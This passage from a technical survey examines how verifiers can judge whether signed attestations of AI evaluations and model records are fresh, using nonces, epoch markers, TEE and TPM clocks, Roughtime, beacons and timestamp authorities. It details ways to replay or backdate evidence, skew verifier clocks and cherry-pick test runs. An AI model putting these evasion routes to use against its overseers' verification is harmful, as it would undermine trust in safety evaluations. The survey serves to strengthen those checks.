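The machine can't have signed this statement before 14:00:00 on the regulator's clock, because the nonce did not exist yet and the chance of guessing it was about 1 in 18 billion billion. It also can't have signed after the answer arrived, so it signed within those four seconds. This proof doesn't depend on the machine's own clock.

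The regulator's two-day error cancels because both readings come from the same clock. In the Galileo tests, a similar cancellation hid the error in the receiver's clock. Here it does no harm, because the regulator is measuring only how much time has passed. A clock that gains five parts per million would misjudge a ten-minute wait by 3 milliseconds. A problem arises only if someone resets the clock during the wait, or if the regulator files the answer under a calendar date, which would be two days out.

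Using a nonce adds a round trip, and the verifier has to store each nonce until the answer comes. *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for devices that apply for certificates. The device first asks the certificate authority for a nonce, which is valid for 600 seconds in the paper's example. The authority doesn't look inside the evidence, so it can't see which nonce the device used. It has to link the nonce to the application through the connection or a transaction number, and if it can't, it must not treat them as linked.

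A verifier can also combine the two methods. If the attester has a tamper-proof but unsynchronised clock, the verifier can use one nonce exchange to measure the difference between their clocks and then rely on timestamps. This resembles the exchange Anderson and colleagues propose for setting a Galileo receiver's clock.

### Dating what the record describes

The four-second exchange doesn't date the test, because the machine may have signed a score that the laboratory stored months ago. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the attester also report how long it has held a value. The verifier adds this to the time since it sent the nonce:

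(*t_now* − *t_nonce*) + (*t_signed* − *t_measured*) < threshold

The verifier's clock supplies the times in the first bracket, and the attester's clock supplies those in the second. If the machine reports that the score is 180 days old and the regulator's limit is 30 days, the regulator rejects the score. Neither clock needs to show the right date, but the attester's must have run steadily for 180 days, and the verifier must trust that the reported age has not been falsified. That trust is hard to justify if the laboratory controls the machine and would benefit from making the test look recent.

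It is safer for the attester to collect values after the nonce arrives. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft standard from October (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), allows a nonce to serve also as an instruction to discard stored values and collect new ones. The verifier still depends on the attester to follow that instruction.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, go further with a method called proof of execution. They point out that existing TEE attestations describe how the environment was set up but not what happened in it later. In a typical proof of execution, the verifier sends a nonce with its request. A trusted component then signs the program, its output, the nonce and a flag that shows whether the program ran without interference. Such proofs already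 existed for small embedded devices, but they relied on hardware features that server processors lack.

Their version for servers uses software to monitor writes to memory while a model runs and clears the flag if any code other than the requested operation tries to change the output. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long as normal with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. They have not reported such figures for a large language model.

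With a proof of this kind, a verifier could date a short test to the time between sending its nonce and receiving the answer. For a six-day test, the verifier would have to send the nonce before the test began and wait six days. It could not obtain such a proof for a test that the laboratory had already finished.

### Epoch identifiers

Nonces add a lot of overhead when many machines send evidence to many verifiers. In the third method that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a distributor broadcasts a new identifier at regular intervals, and each identifier starts a new period, or epoch. The attester includes the latest identifier in its signed evidence, and the verifier compares it with the latest one it has received. Only the distributor needs a clock, so errors in the other parties' clocks don't matter. However, the attester and verifier must trust the distributor and the channel that delivers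 the identifiers.

Epoch identifiers don't reach everyone at the same moment, so the verifier has to accept a few recent ones. Suppose the distributor sends one every minute and some attesters receive it two minutes later than the verifier does. Those attesters may still be using an identifier almost three minutes after the verifier received it, when the verifier has already received two more. The verifier therefore needs to accept at least the last three. Evidence up to three minutes old can then pass, and so can a second copy of the same evidence, because an epoch identifier, unlike a nonce, is meant to be used more than once.

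Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) are turning this idea into a standard in *Epoch Markers*. Their draft offers several kinds of identifier, including timestamps, random-looking values and counters that only increase. A dishonest attester can predict a bare counter and sign evidence for a later epoch in advance, unless the evidence must also include the distributor's signature on the counter.

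The draft also has a solution for busy verification services, which may struggle to store a nonce for every session. The service's servers share a secret key and issue challenges that contain the current time and a tag made with that key. When an answer comes back, any server can check the tag and read the time, so none of them has to store the challenge. But the service then depends on synchronised clocks again, although all of them are its own.

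An attacker who controls the delivery of epoch identifiers can alter, block or delay them. Altering them could keep all participants in one epoch forever, which Birkholz and colleagues describe as "freezing time". Blocking them could make one machine's evidence permanently out of date. Delay is harder to deal with, and may lead the verifier to accept old evidence from a machine that an attacker has since taken over. Signing the identifiers prevents alteration, and a suitable channel can detect missing or reordered messages, but neither measure reveals that every message is late. Narula and Humphreys proved the same limit for satellite signals, and a verifier that relies on epoch identifiers may not even have its own clock to check them against.

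### Sokolov's two studies

A nonce is useful only if the verifier checks that the nonce in the answer matches the one it sent. Sokolov tested this twice in 2026 with an emulated Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements of a machine's software and signs them on request.

The first study used a synthetic record of an AI agent's action. A simple program checked four cases in place of a full verifier.

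| What the program received | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The expected measurements and the current nonce | Attested |
| A different measurement for the model | Contested |
| An earlier answer, presented against a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome attached to a genuine answer | Rejected |

All four verdicts were as designed. The model's measurement was a placeholder, not the hash of a real model. The "expired" verdict came only from a mismatched nonce. Sokolov did not test evidence past an expiry date, so the study does not show how such a system would handle a wrong clock.

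The second study, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026), replaced the simple program with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that follows the IETF architecture. Veraison has a separate module, or scheme, for each type of evidence. With the tpm-enacttrust scheme, it returned "affirming", its term for a pass, for genuine evidence and "contraindicated" when Sokolov changed the outcome or altered one byte of the signed data.

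It also accepted a replayed answer. Veraison created a new nonce for each session and copied it into its signed result, but this scheme never compared that nonce with the one in the evidence. The old answer had a genuine signature and the expected measurements, so it passed every test the scheme applied. A relying party that saw the session's nonce in the result could easily have assumed that Veraison had checked it against the evidence.

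Sokolov's fix makes the nonce in the evidence available to Veraison's policy rules and adds a rule that compares it with the session's nonce. He then submitted the same evidence to two sessions. The verdict was "affirming" in the session the chip had signed the evidence for and "contraindicated" in the new one.

To find out how widespread the gap was, he read the source code of four other schemes.

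| Scheme | What Sokolov did | Does the original scheme compare the nonce? |
|---|---|---|
| tpm-enacttrust | Ran it from start to finish | No |
| parsec-tpm | Read the source code | No |
| psa-iot | Read the source code | Yes |
| arm-cca | Read the source code | Yes |
| sevsnp | Read the source code | Yes |

The finding for tpm-enacttrust is solid, because the missing comparison is in the verifier's software and using a real chip would not add it. Without a run, the finding for parsec-tpm and the favorable findings for the other three are less certain. Sokolov describes the affected scheme as deployed, but also calls it a reference scheme and "not a deployed production trust service". The study therefore doesn't show that anyone relied on a replayed attestation in practice.

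Sokolov reported the gap to Veraison's maintainers on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available for comparison and adds replay tests. A maintainer approved it, but it doesn't include the rule that makes the comparison, so operators may still have to add one.

### Nonces in attestations of AI models

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, build the verifier's nonce into a design for running language models on confidential data. In one of their examples, two banks want to know what kinds of suspicious activity their lists of flagged accounts have in common, without showing each other the lists. The model runs in a TEE, which signs a statement about the model's weights and another about each private input. A further statement ties these to the system prompt and the model's output:

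Sign(Hash(prompt, input statement, model statement, output), nonce)

The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of whatever it is allowed to see, and confirms that the nonce is the one it issued for the session. For the private parts, it compares the hashes with the owners' published commitments.

To save time, the TEE hashes the model's weights once at startup and uses that hash for every answer, so a signature made today may cover a measurement made last week. This is safe if nobody can change the weights in the TEE's protected memory, but Chantasantitam and colleagues, in their work on proof of execution, warn that attackers could exploit flaws in widely used machine-learning libraries to replace the weights after the TEE has measured them. The nonce would still match, because it shows only that the signature is new.

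*AEX* (2026) proposes attestations for language-model APIs. It makes the client's nonce optional so that existing software keeps working, but strongly encourages one where freshness matters. To detect replays, the client also needs a rule about which answers to accept, such as a time limit.

### Where nonces cannot serve

Someone who first reads a record months later may find in it a nonce (a random number) from an earlier verifier, but the laboratory could have made that number up. The nonce dates the signature only if the reader trusts the earlier verifier's note of when it sent the number. Sending a new nonce now would show only that the machine can still sign.

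*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests how developers train, fine-tune and evaluate large models. The regulator or customer who eventually reads the evidence doesn't take part in the exchange. Someone else requests the operation, receives the evidence and passes it on. The paper therefore recommends a challenge derived from a timestamp instead of a nonce.

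A timestamp is a weaker challenge because anyone can write down a past or future time. The TEE signs whatever challenge it receives, so a laboratory that made the request itself, or cooperated with whoever did, could choose the date. Chantasantitam and colleagues used the Tamarin program to prove six security goals, including key secrecy and the integrity of inputs and outputs, but none of these goals covers whether the evidence is recent. The timestamp would be much better evidence if a source outside the laboratory's control signed it.

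They make an exception for a model's individual answers, where a company might run the same prompt many times and present only the most favourable result. Verifiers could limit the time for such attempts by publishing nonces that soon expire. The company could still make several attempts with one nonce before it expired, so they suggest that verifiers also ask for attestations that cover the whole conversation.

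Nonces are harder to use when a record has many readers. If a thousand customers each want their own proof of freshness, all of them must send nonces before the machine signs. The machine could answer each one separately, or combine the nonces into a single hash and sign that, as a time-stamping service does with documents. Duddu and He use a hash tree in a similar way, to cover several parties' results with one hardware attestation. They describe each party's entry in the tree as containing its request and the output. The entry would also need to contain that party's nonce, or all the parties would have to trust a shared one. Neither arrangement suits a published safety report, because the laboratory can't know in advance who will read it.

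Offline readers can't send a nonce or receive the latest epoch identifier. The October draft by Birkholz and colleagues covers attesters that send evidence unprompted, either once or continuously, but the evidence must still include something from an outside source that lets the verifier judge its age. An inspector who opens a laboratory's file on a disconnected computer can check the signature and read the timestamp, but can compare the timestamp only with that computer's clock.

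## Where can trustworthy time come from?

An inspector with a disconnected computer has to rely on a date that someone attached to the record earlier, or on a clock that someone set correctly. Both can come from several sources, each of which requires trust in a different party. Each source supports only some claims about whether an event happened before or after a given time, or about the order of events.

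### Time-stamping authorities

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out the usual protocol for time-stamping authorities in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (RFC 3161). The laboratory sends the authority the hash of its report, preferably with a nonce, and the authority returns a token containing a signed time and serial number. The authority signs tokens with a key used only for this purpose and does not name the laboratory in them.

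A token gives the latest date a report could have been made but not the earliest, so a report from 2024 and one from this morning would get the same kind of token today.

The authority can state how accurate its time is. If a token gives 12:00:00 with an accuracy of 2 seconds, the authority issued it between 11:59:58 and 12:00:02, so a cautious reader would conclude only that the report existed by 12:00:02. If another token with the same accuracy gives 12:00:03, the reader can't tell which token came first, because the order is certain only if the times differ by more than 4 seconds. The authority can remove this ambiguity by marking its tokens as strictly ordered.

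The reader has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of its key. The protocol requires "a trustworthy source of time" but sets no overall security requirements, and leaves customers to judge each authority's published policy. If someone steals the key, they can issue backdated tokens, so readers can no longer trust any token signed with it, even genuine ones. As precautions, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues and that customers get tokens from two authorities.

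Keys also weaken as computers improve. A laboratory that needs to prove the date of a report for decades should have the old token stamped again while its signature is still secure.

Someone on the network could delay the laboratory's request, but this would only make the date on the token later. The later date would weaken the laboratory's evidence without letting anyone backdate a report.

### Transparency logs

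A transparency log combines the hashes of its entries into a single hash, the root, as a time-stamping service does with documents. When the laboratory submits an entry, it gets back an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. Anyone who kept an earlier root can check that the operator has only added entries since. Outside parties called witnesses make this check regularly and sign the roots they have checked. Their signatures make it hard for the operator to show different logs to different people.

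A log, like a hash chain, is good evidence of the order of entries but not of their dates. An inclusion proof contains no time, so someone trustworthy must have recorded when a root covering the entry appeared.

Sigstore records software and model signatures in a log called Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the first version of Rekor took the time of each entry from its own internal clock, which outsiders could not verify. Rekor signed this time but stored it outside the append-only structure, so the operator could have changed it without detection. A user could easily have assumed that the log protected the date as well as the entry.

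Rekor version 2, whose public log opened in October 2025, no longer supplies times. Instead, the signer's software gets a signed timestamp from a separate authority, according to Sigstore's release announcement, *Rekor v2 GA*.

NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a signing tool that uses the new log only if the user has set up such an authority, which is a sensible default.

Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature, not just the signed file. By default, its software uses a timestamp authority run by Sigstore, which also runs the log. A user who wants the date and the log entry to come from different organisations has to choose another authority, such as DigiCert's. Sigstore had not yet added witnesses when it announced version 2, but NVIDIA's guide lists them as part of the design.

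### Network time and its authenticated form

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). It uses a two-way exchange like the one Anderson and colleagues describe, but estimates a single offset by assuming that both messages took equally long. Ordinary NTP has essentially no protection against forgery, so anyone who controls the connection can supply a false time.

Network Time Security (NTS) authenticates the server's replies. An attacker can no longer change the time in a message but can still delay the message, and it will pass authentication however late it arrives. As with a Galileo receiver, the defence is to limit the round-trip time, which works only if the computer can measure a few seconds correctly.

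NTS also doesn't protect against a dishonest server. IETF's *Roughtime* (2022), an early draft of another time protocol, notes that NTS authenticates the server but gives the client no evidence to show others if the server misbehaves. And a computer without even an approximate date has trouble starting NTS, because it must first check that the server's certificate has not expired.

Network time only sets a clock, so it doesn't directly support any claim about a record. A reader who later finds that clock's time in a laboratory's log still has to trust that the laboratory set the clock and copied its reading honestly.

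### Roughtime

Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, describe an experimental protocol that leaves evidence when a server gives a wrong time. The client sends a nonce, and the server signs a reply that covers the nonce, the time and a radius, which is the server's stated maximum error. A reply of 12:00:00 with a radius of 3 seconds is a signed statement that the true time was between 11:59:57 and 12:00:03. The client starts with a list of the servers' long-term public keys, so it can check a certificate without knowing the date.

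The client queries at least three servers, run by different parties, one after another. It makes each new nonce by hashing the previous server's whole reply with a random number. Each reply must therefore be later than the one before it, and anyone can verify this order afterwards.

Suppose server A correctly answers 12:00:00 and server B, asked next, answers 11:50:00, each with a radius of 3 seconds. B answered later, but its time is almost ten minutes before A's even at the limits of their radii, so at least one of them must have signed a false time. The client can send the signed replies as proof to whoever maintains its list of servers.

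If the client had asked B first, the times would have been 11:50:00 and then 12:00:00, which is a possible order. The client therefore goes through the whole sequence twice, so that A's first answer comes before B's second and the contradiction appears.

The proof doesn't show which server was wrong. Ladd and Dansarie leave open who should judge such reports and decide which servers to remove, although they call these arrangements essential for security. They also warn that a valid reply doesn't prove its time is correct. If all the servers were wrong by the same amount, the client would find no contradiction.

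Roughtime servers are supposed to send occasional replies with wrong times and invalid signatures, so that developers soon notice if their software skips the signature check. Skipped checks are a common weakness in security software, and a similar practice might have exposed the missing nonce comparison that Sokolov found in Veraison.

Because the replies are signed, a laboratory could also use them to date a record. Hashing a report into the nonce would show that the report existed by the time stated in the reply, and including an earlier reply in the report would show that the laboratory finished the report after that reply. Both uses require trust in the server and its key, since anyone who stole the key could sign false times for as long as it was valid. The draft by Ladd and Dansarie has reached the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication.

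### The security chip's clock

A machine can also keep its own time. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that Sokolov emulated, includes in its signed answers the number of milliseconds it has been powered. It also includes how many times it has been reset and how many restarts there have been since the last reset, such as when the machine wakes from hibernation. The owner can move the millisecond count forward but can't move it back without clearing the chip.

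These counters are evidence of order and elapsed time. If two answers from one chip show the same number of resets and restarts, and their clock readings differ by an hour, the chip ran for about an hour between them. If the second answer has a higher reset count, the machine rebooted in between, unless someone cleared the chip. The clock stops when the power is off, so it doesn't give a calendar date unless someone has linked one of its readings to an outside time.

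The owner may also be able to change the clock's speed. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that an owner can configure a TPM's clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a test score held for 180 days would appear to be about 122 days old. A verifier that relies on the chip for a score's age needs to know how the owner has configured the clock.

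### Intel and AMD TEEs

How far a TEE's time can be trusted depends on how much control its design leaves the machine's operator over the clock. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program, called an enclave. Its built-in function for trusted time has been deprecated since 2020. First-generation enclaves had to get the reading of the processor's counter, which increases at a constant rate, from the operating system. Newer enclaves can read the counter directly, but the operating system can interrupt them at any moment and change the counter before they resume.

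Some designs for smaller devices have a similar weakness. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a toolkit in which enclaves read a count of ticks since the device last restarted. Any firmware at the highest privilege level can set that count, so the enclave has to trust all such firmware.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines and are meant to provide stronger guarantees about time. Intel's specification, as quoted on the Linux kernel mailing list, describes a trusted counter that starts from zero when the host creates the virtual machine and only increases. Nakajima, an Intel engineer, explains that if the host changes the setting this counter depends on, the processor returns an error instead of entering the virtual machine.

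On AMD machines, the host's hypervisor normally controls the counter each virtual machine reads. *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Dadhania, 2023) presents a feature that stops a malicious hypervisor from making time appear to run backwards or far too fast. *Add Secure TSC support for SNP guests* (Dadhania, 2024) states that the hypervisor can't change the feature's parameters once the virtual machine has started.

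A protected counter can still be inaccurate. *x86/sev* (2025), a correction posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in July, reports that the frequency given to virtual machines with Secure TSC was typically about 0.2% off. Even without an attack, a clock relying on that frequency would be off by almost three minutes after a day, or about 17 minutes after a six-day test. The correction makes Linux use a more accurate figure.

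Neither company's counter gives the date. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* states that the TDX counter does not have to match real time, and that a virtual machine can get secure calendar time from an authenticated server. Kleen and Reshetova have also disabled the clock that the host normally offers to virtual machines, because the host could falsify it.

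The server alone would not be enough, because the host carries the messages and can delay them. But a virtual machine with a protected counter can measure the round trip and reject a reply that takes too long. An SGX enclave can't do this reliably if the host can also change the enclave's counter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how trustworthy digital clocks are, finds that the trusted timers available in TEEs lack secure synchronisation, and that existing protections for network messages inside SGX do not stop the host from delaying those messages.

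*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) assumes that the host can also pause a virtual machine at will. Software that gets the time from a server might then be paused and not sign the record until an hour later, so it should read the counter again just before signing.

SEV-SNP's threat model also matters when a laboratory owns its machines, because it covers attacks by the host's software but assumes that whoever has the hardware won't attack it physically. Asad and colleagues add that researchers have extracted a secret from first-generation chips that can be used to forge attestations. A forger could put any time in those attestations. A laboratory that tests its own model on its own machines might have a reason to falsify a safety test, whereas a cloud company may have little reason to help a customer do so.

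### Keeping time with a group of TEEs

Researchers have tried to give SGX enclaves a reliable clock by having several machines check one another. In a protocol called Triad, an interrupted enclave treats its clock as unreliable until it gets the time from an enclave on another machine or, if that fails, from a remote server. The original implementation was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues built their own from the published description.

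Researchers found that Triad's clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 9.5 seconds a day, even without interference. NTP's standard tolerance is 15 parts per million. They attribute the drift to calibrating the clocks over about a second, while NTP calibrates over periods from 16 seconds to 36 hours. They also found that an operator could distort the clock on one machine, and that if it ran fast, the error spread to uncompromised machines because Triad always adopts the highest timestamp it receives.

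*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) presents their replacement, which uses the other machines only to check a clock and never to set it. Each enclave calibrates its clock with a remote server over a longer period. To give out the time, it then needs mutual agreement with other machines every second or two.

| Test with three enclaves | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| Drift on one machine, no interference | Hundreds of microseconds per second or more | At most about 0.3 microseconds per second |
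| Error across several machines, no interference | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Within 1 millisecond |
| Clock of an enclave whose host tries to slow it | Loses 93 milliseconds per second | Stays within 130 microseconds |

A loss of 93 milliseconds per second adds up to more than two hours a day. With TriHaRd, the interference mainly reduced the affected enclave's availability, to 60%, while the honest enclaves could still give the time in 99.98% of cases. Bettinger and colleagues ran the interference tests on a single server and simulated the manipulation in the enclave's own code, so the results are less certain for attacks on real clusters.

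The design also requires a majority of hosts to be honest, so in a group of three, at most one can be malicious. That requirement is plausible if three organisations each run a machine, but a laboratory that runs all three controls every host, and its enclaves could agree on a wrong time.

### Clocks in AI chips

Some proposals for governing AI hardware would have chips stop working when a licence expires. Shavit's snapshots of model weights would be more useful to an inspector if the chip could date them. Both uses need a clock that the chip's owner can't change, which is harder than protecting a virtual machine from its host.

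A chip without power keeps no time unless it has a battery. When it restarts, it needs an outside source for the current time, and the owner controls its network connection. The owner also has the chip for years and can attack it physically, which SEV-SNP's threat model excludes. A licence for a fixed amount of computation avoids the need for a date, because the chip only has to count its own work, though the chip still needs memory that the owner can't reset to an earlier count. Counting work can't replace a date for snapshots, because the inspector wants to know when the training took place.

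### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new unpredictable number at regular intervals. NIST has run one that publishes 512 random bits every minute, with a signature and a link to earlier values. In drand, another beacon, several organisations produce each value jointly.

A beacon value works like a nonce that everyone receives. A record that contains the value from 09:00 must have been made after 09:00, because nobody could have known the value before then. Someone who opens the record years later can look up when the beacon published the value, which they couldn't do with a nonce from an unknown verifier. The value doesn't show how long after 09:00 the record was made, since anyone can copy an old value into a new record.

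The reader has to trust that nobody learned the value early and that the archive gives the right time for it. A single operator could leak a value before publishing it. With drand, enough members would have to collude to learn values early, but they could then compute them as far ahead as they liked.

### An evaluation between a beacon value and a timestamp

A laboratory can combine a beacon with a time-stamping authority to establish the earliest and latest times a test could have taken place. For example, a regulator with a bank of 10,000 questions could announce that the test will use the beacon value from 09:00 on 8 September.

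1. At 09:00:00 the beacon publishes its value, *R*.
2. The laboratory hashes *R* together with the hashes of the model and the question bank, and uses the result to select 500 questions.
3. It runs the test and signs a report containing *R*, the hashes, the answers and the score.
4. It sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a token for 12:30:00 with an accuracy of 1 second.

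If *t* is the time of signing, then:

09:00:00 < *t* < 12:30:01

The laboratory signed the report within a window of about three and a half hours, regardless of what its own clocks showed. Someone who wasn't involved can reach the same conclusion ten years later, as long as the beacon's archive and the authority's token are still trustworthy.

The contents of the report could still be false. The laboratory could have made up the score at noon without running the model. It could also have tested a different model from the one it sells, since the hash identifies the weights in the report but not the weights used in the product. A TEE that runs the test and signs the result would address the first problem, and attestations from the deployed model would help with the second.

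The answers could also be older than 09:00. If the laboratory already had the question bank, it could have run all 10,000 questions in August and looked up the answers to the 500 it needed. The beacon would then date the selection of the questions but not the test. The regulator can prevent this by keeping the questions secret until after 09:00.

Announcing in advance which beacon value will be used also matters, because the laboratory could otherwise choose among the 210 values published between 09:00 and 12:30, each of which selects different questions. If a weak model had a 5% chance of passing with any one selection, trying ten independent selections would give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Fixing the value in advance leaves only one selection. The laboratory could still run those 500 questions several times and report the best score, unless the rules also require the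 model's random settings to be derived from *R*.

Nor would the report reveal that the laboratory changed the model at 13:00, or that the model failed the same test at 15:00.

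## Does the same failure hold when the verifier cannot check the time?

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Galileo receivers accepted signals more than two days old because their clocks were wrong by about the same amount. This failure can also occur outside satellite navigation, wherever a check compares two times, one party can influence both, and the verifier has no independent evidence to contradict the result.

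For a signed record, the two times are the date stated in the record and the reading on the verifier's clock. The difference between them is the record's apparent age:

apparent age = true age + error of the verifier's clock − error of the stated date

Suppose a laboratory correctly dates a report 3 March, and a regulator accepts reports up to 30 days old. On 3 September the report is 184 days old, so a regulator with a correct clock refuses it. If someone has set the clock back 177 days, to 10 March, the report appears to be 7 days old and the regulator accepts it. The same happens if the clock is correct but the report is falsely dated 27 August.

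An outsider can't change a record's date without breaking the signature, so they can only present an old record and try to influence the clock. But the laboratory can sign any date, so it can make an old result look new without altering the regulator's clock. The Galileo failure applies fully if the laboratory also controls that clock, and a simpler failure occurs if the laboratory supplies the only times the reader has. Nonces and outside timestamps each prevent part of the problem.

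Independent evidence helps only if it bears on the clock used to make the decision. Narula and Humphreys discuss an earlier proposal to detect delays by comparing several master clocks. They object that an adversary could delay only the messages to the receiver, not those between the masters. The masters would then agree while the receiver's clock was wrong.

### Kerberos

Kerberos, MIT's system for logging in to network services, uses timestamps to detect replays. The user's computer sends the service a ticket from a central server and an authenticator, a short encrypted message containing the time. The service rejects the request if that time is too far from the time on its own clock. An authenticator is typically valid for five minutes.

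*Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System* (Bellovin and Merritt, 1990) points out that if someone can mislead a computer about the time, an old authenticator will pass "without any trouble at all". Many computers at the time set their clocks with unauthenticated protocols, although better ones existed. Even with correct clocks, someone could replay an authenticator within its five-minute lifetime. The original design required services to remember every authenticator they had recently accepted, but nobody had implemented this.

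Bellovin and Merritt also questioned building an authentication system on a secure time service, because a secure time service itself needs authentication. They proposed that the service a user contacts send a nonce instead. This would add two messages each time someone used a ticket, and the service would have to remember its outstanding nonces. As a compromise, they suggested using nonces for the first login and for reaching the time service, using timestamps afterwards, and letting any service insist on a nonce. They noted that Kerberos users have to trust the time server as well as the client, the service and the authentication server. A regulator that relies on dated attestations likewise trusts whoever supplies the time, even if its procedures never mention that supplier.

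Others in the field were also concerned about clocks. In February 1992, Kohl recommended Li Gong's new paper, "A Security Risk of Depending on Synchronized Clocks", to the Kerberos mailing list in a message headed *OS Review article*.

Correcting a clock doesn't necessarily end the risk. If a machine signs an attestation while its clock is a day fast, the attestation keeps the later date, so it will still look new the next day.

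### Certificates and network time

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner for a limited period. The issuer can revoke it early, for example if the private key is stolen. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, conference paper, February 2016) explains that if someone sets a computer's clock back, the computer may accept certificates that have since expired or been revoked.

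They give two examples. In mid-2014, issuers revoked more than 100,000 certificates because of a software flaw called Heartbleed, and a computer set back to that time might still accept them. A computer set back to 2008 might accept certificates for keys generated by a faulty version of the Debian operating system. Those keys had only 15 to 17 bits of randomness, or at most about 131,000 possibilities, so someone could try them all and sign new messages with the right one. In such cases a slow clock can lead a computer to accept forged messages as well as old ones.

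A computer accepts a revoked certificate only if its other checks also fail. Malhotra and colleagues note that several major browsers accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the service that lists revocations.

The size of the clock error needed depends on how long each system treats a signed statement as valid. Malhotra and colleagues give an error of years for web certificates, months for signed internet address records, days for routing records and minutes for Kerberos. Amazon's S3 storage service accepted requests up to 15 minutes old.

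A verifier with a slow clock can still use a counter to detect an old record, but only if it has kept the last value it received. Signed lists of internet routing records, for example, carry numbers that only increase, so that nobody can substitute an old list. Malhotra and colleagues warn that this protection can fail if a change to the clock causes the computer to discard the last number it received.

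Clocks are often wrong without any attack. On 19 November 2012, the clocks on two of the US Naval Observatory's time servers jumped back about 12 years, and login servers, telephone exchanges and routers failed. When Malhotra and colleagues scanned the internet in April 2015, about 10.1 million addresses answered their time requests, and 1.7 million of those gave a time that was off by at least 10 seconds. They think most of these did little harm to others, because the Network Time Protocol is normally good at discarding bad sources.

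In these examples an outsider or a fault changes the clock, but *zk-X509* (2026) considers a user who has a motive to give a false time. The system lets people use an ordinary certificate to prove their identity on a blockchain without revealing the certificate. The user supplies the time at which the certificate was supposedly valid, so someone with an expired certificate could give a time before it expired. To limit this, the blockchain refuses any time that is later than its own or, by default, more than an hour earlier.

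Even with an independent clock, a user can still mislead the system. If their certificate was revoked this morning, they can present yesterday's revocation list as long as it has not expired. This gap lasts until the next list is due, typically 24 hours and up to 72 for some Korean issuers. The clock reduces the possible error from years to hours or days.

### Time protocols that use TESLA

In *Experimental Evaluation of Attacks on TESLA-secured Time Synchronization Protocols*, Teichel and Hildermeier (2018) tested what happens when a receiver uses TESLA to authenticate the messages that set its clock. The receiver needs its clock to judge whether a message arrived before the message's key became public, and then uses the message to adjust that clock.

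Teichel and Hildermeier examined two protocols for networks of wireless sensors. In the simpler one, ASTS, the receiver uses the same clock to check whether messages are late and adjusts that clock based on the messages it accepts. Delayed messages slowed the clock, which allowed longer delays to pass the check. Eventually the clock was so far behind that the receiver accepted forged messages. They concluded that a capable attacker would always succeed eventually, whatever settings the designers chose.

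The settings affected only how long the first forgery took to succeed. With 0.1-second intervals, it succeeded in interval 58 when the sender disclosed keys after two intervals, and in interval 18 when the sender disclosed them after three. Disclosing keys later lets an ordinary TESLA receiver tolerate more clock error, but here it also allowed each message to arrive later.

The other protocol, TinySeRSync, checks for late messages using a separate clock that neighbouring devices set through two-way exchanges. Gradual delays had no cumulative effect on this clock, so the first attack never worked. But the protocol divides time into alternating short and long intervals, and it checked only that a message had arrived in a short interval, not which one. A message that was late by a full cycle therefore passed, even though its key was already public.

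Teichel and Hildermeier wrote their own software to imitate both protocols, because they found no public code for ASTS and could not get TinySeRSync's old code to run. Their results are therefore strong evidence about the designs but weaker about any product. They stress that they found no fault in TESLA when it protects other kinds of data.

Their remedy is to limit how much delay the receiver will tolerate and to reset regularly through two-way communication. The limit only slows the attack, and the reset must come before the attack could have succeeded. A companion paper, Teichel, Sibold and Hildermeier (2018), *Delayed Authentication and Delayed Measurement Application in One-Way Synchronization*, adds that using several time sources would make the attack harder.

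Software that checks AI records could accidentally recreate the arrangement in ASTS. If a verifier treated the latest timestamp in a laboratory's log as the current time, the laboratory would control the clock used to check its own records.

### Published tests on AI records

Three searches of arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no published test that changed a verifier's clock while the verifier was checking an AI attestation. The searches covered only arXiv, so such a test may exist elsewhere.

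The nearest test is in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes signed evidence about halts of AI agents. The experiment shifted the evidence's timestamps by up to 600 seconds in either direction and kept the verifier's clock fixed. The verifier accepted evidence timestamped within 300 seconds of its clock and rejected everything beyond that, with the same result for all 1,000 records at each offset. Because the rule uses only the difference between the timestamp and the clock, evidence that is 600 seconds old should pass if the verifier's clock is 600 seconds slow, but the experiment did not include this case.

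Dhekne (2026) tested replay directly in *Modelstamp*, which describes a software library that checks a saved model before loading it. The library compares the model with a manifest, a separate file containing the model's hash and details of the software used to save it. A tag made with a shared secret key can protect the manifest. The library rejected an altered model, an unsigned replacement and a replacement signed with the wrong key, but it accepted an older model with its own valid manifest.

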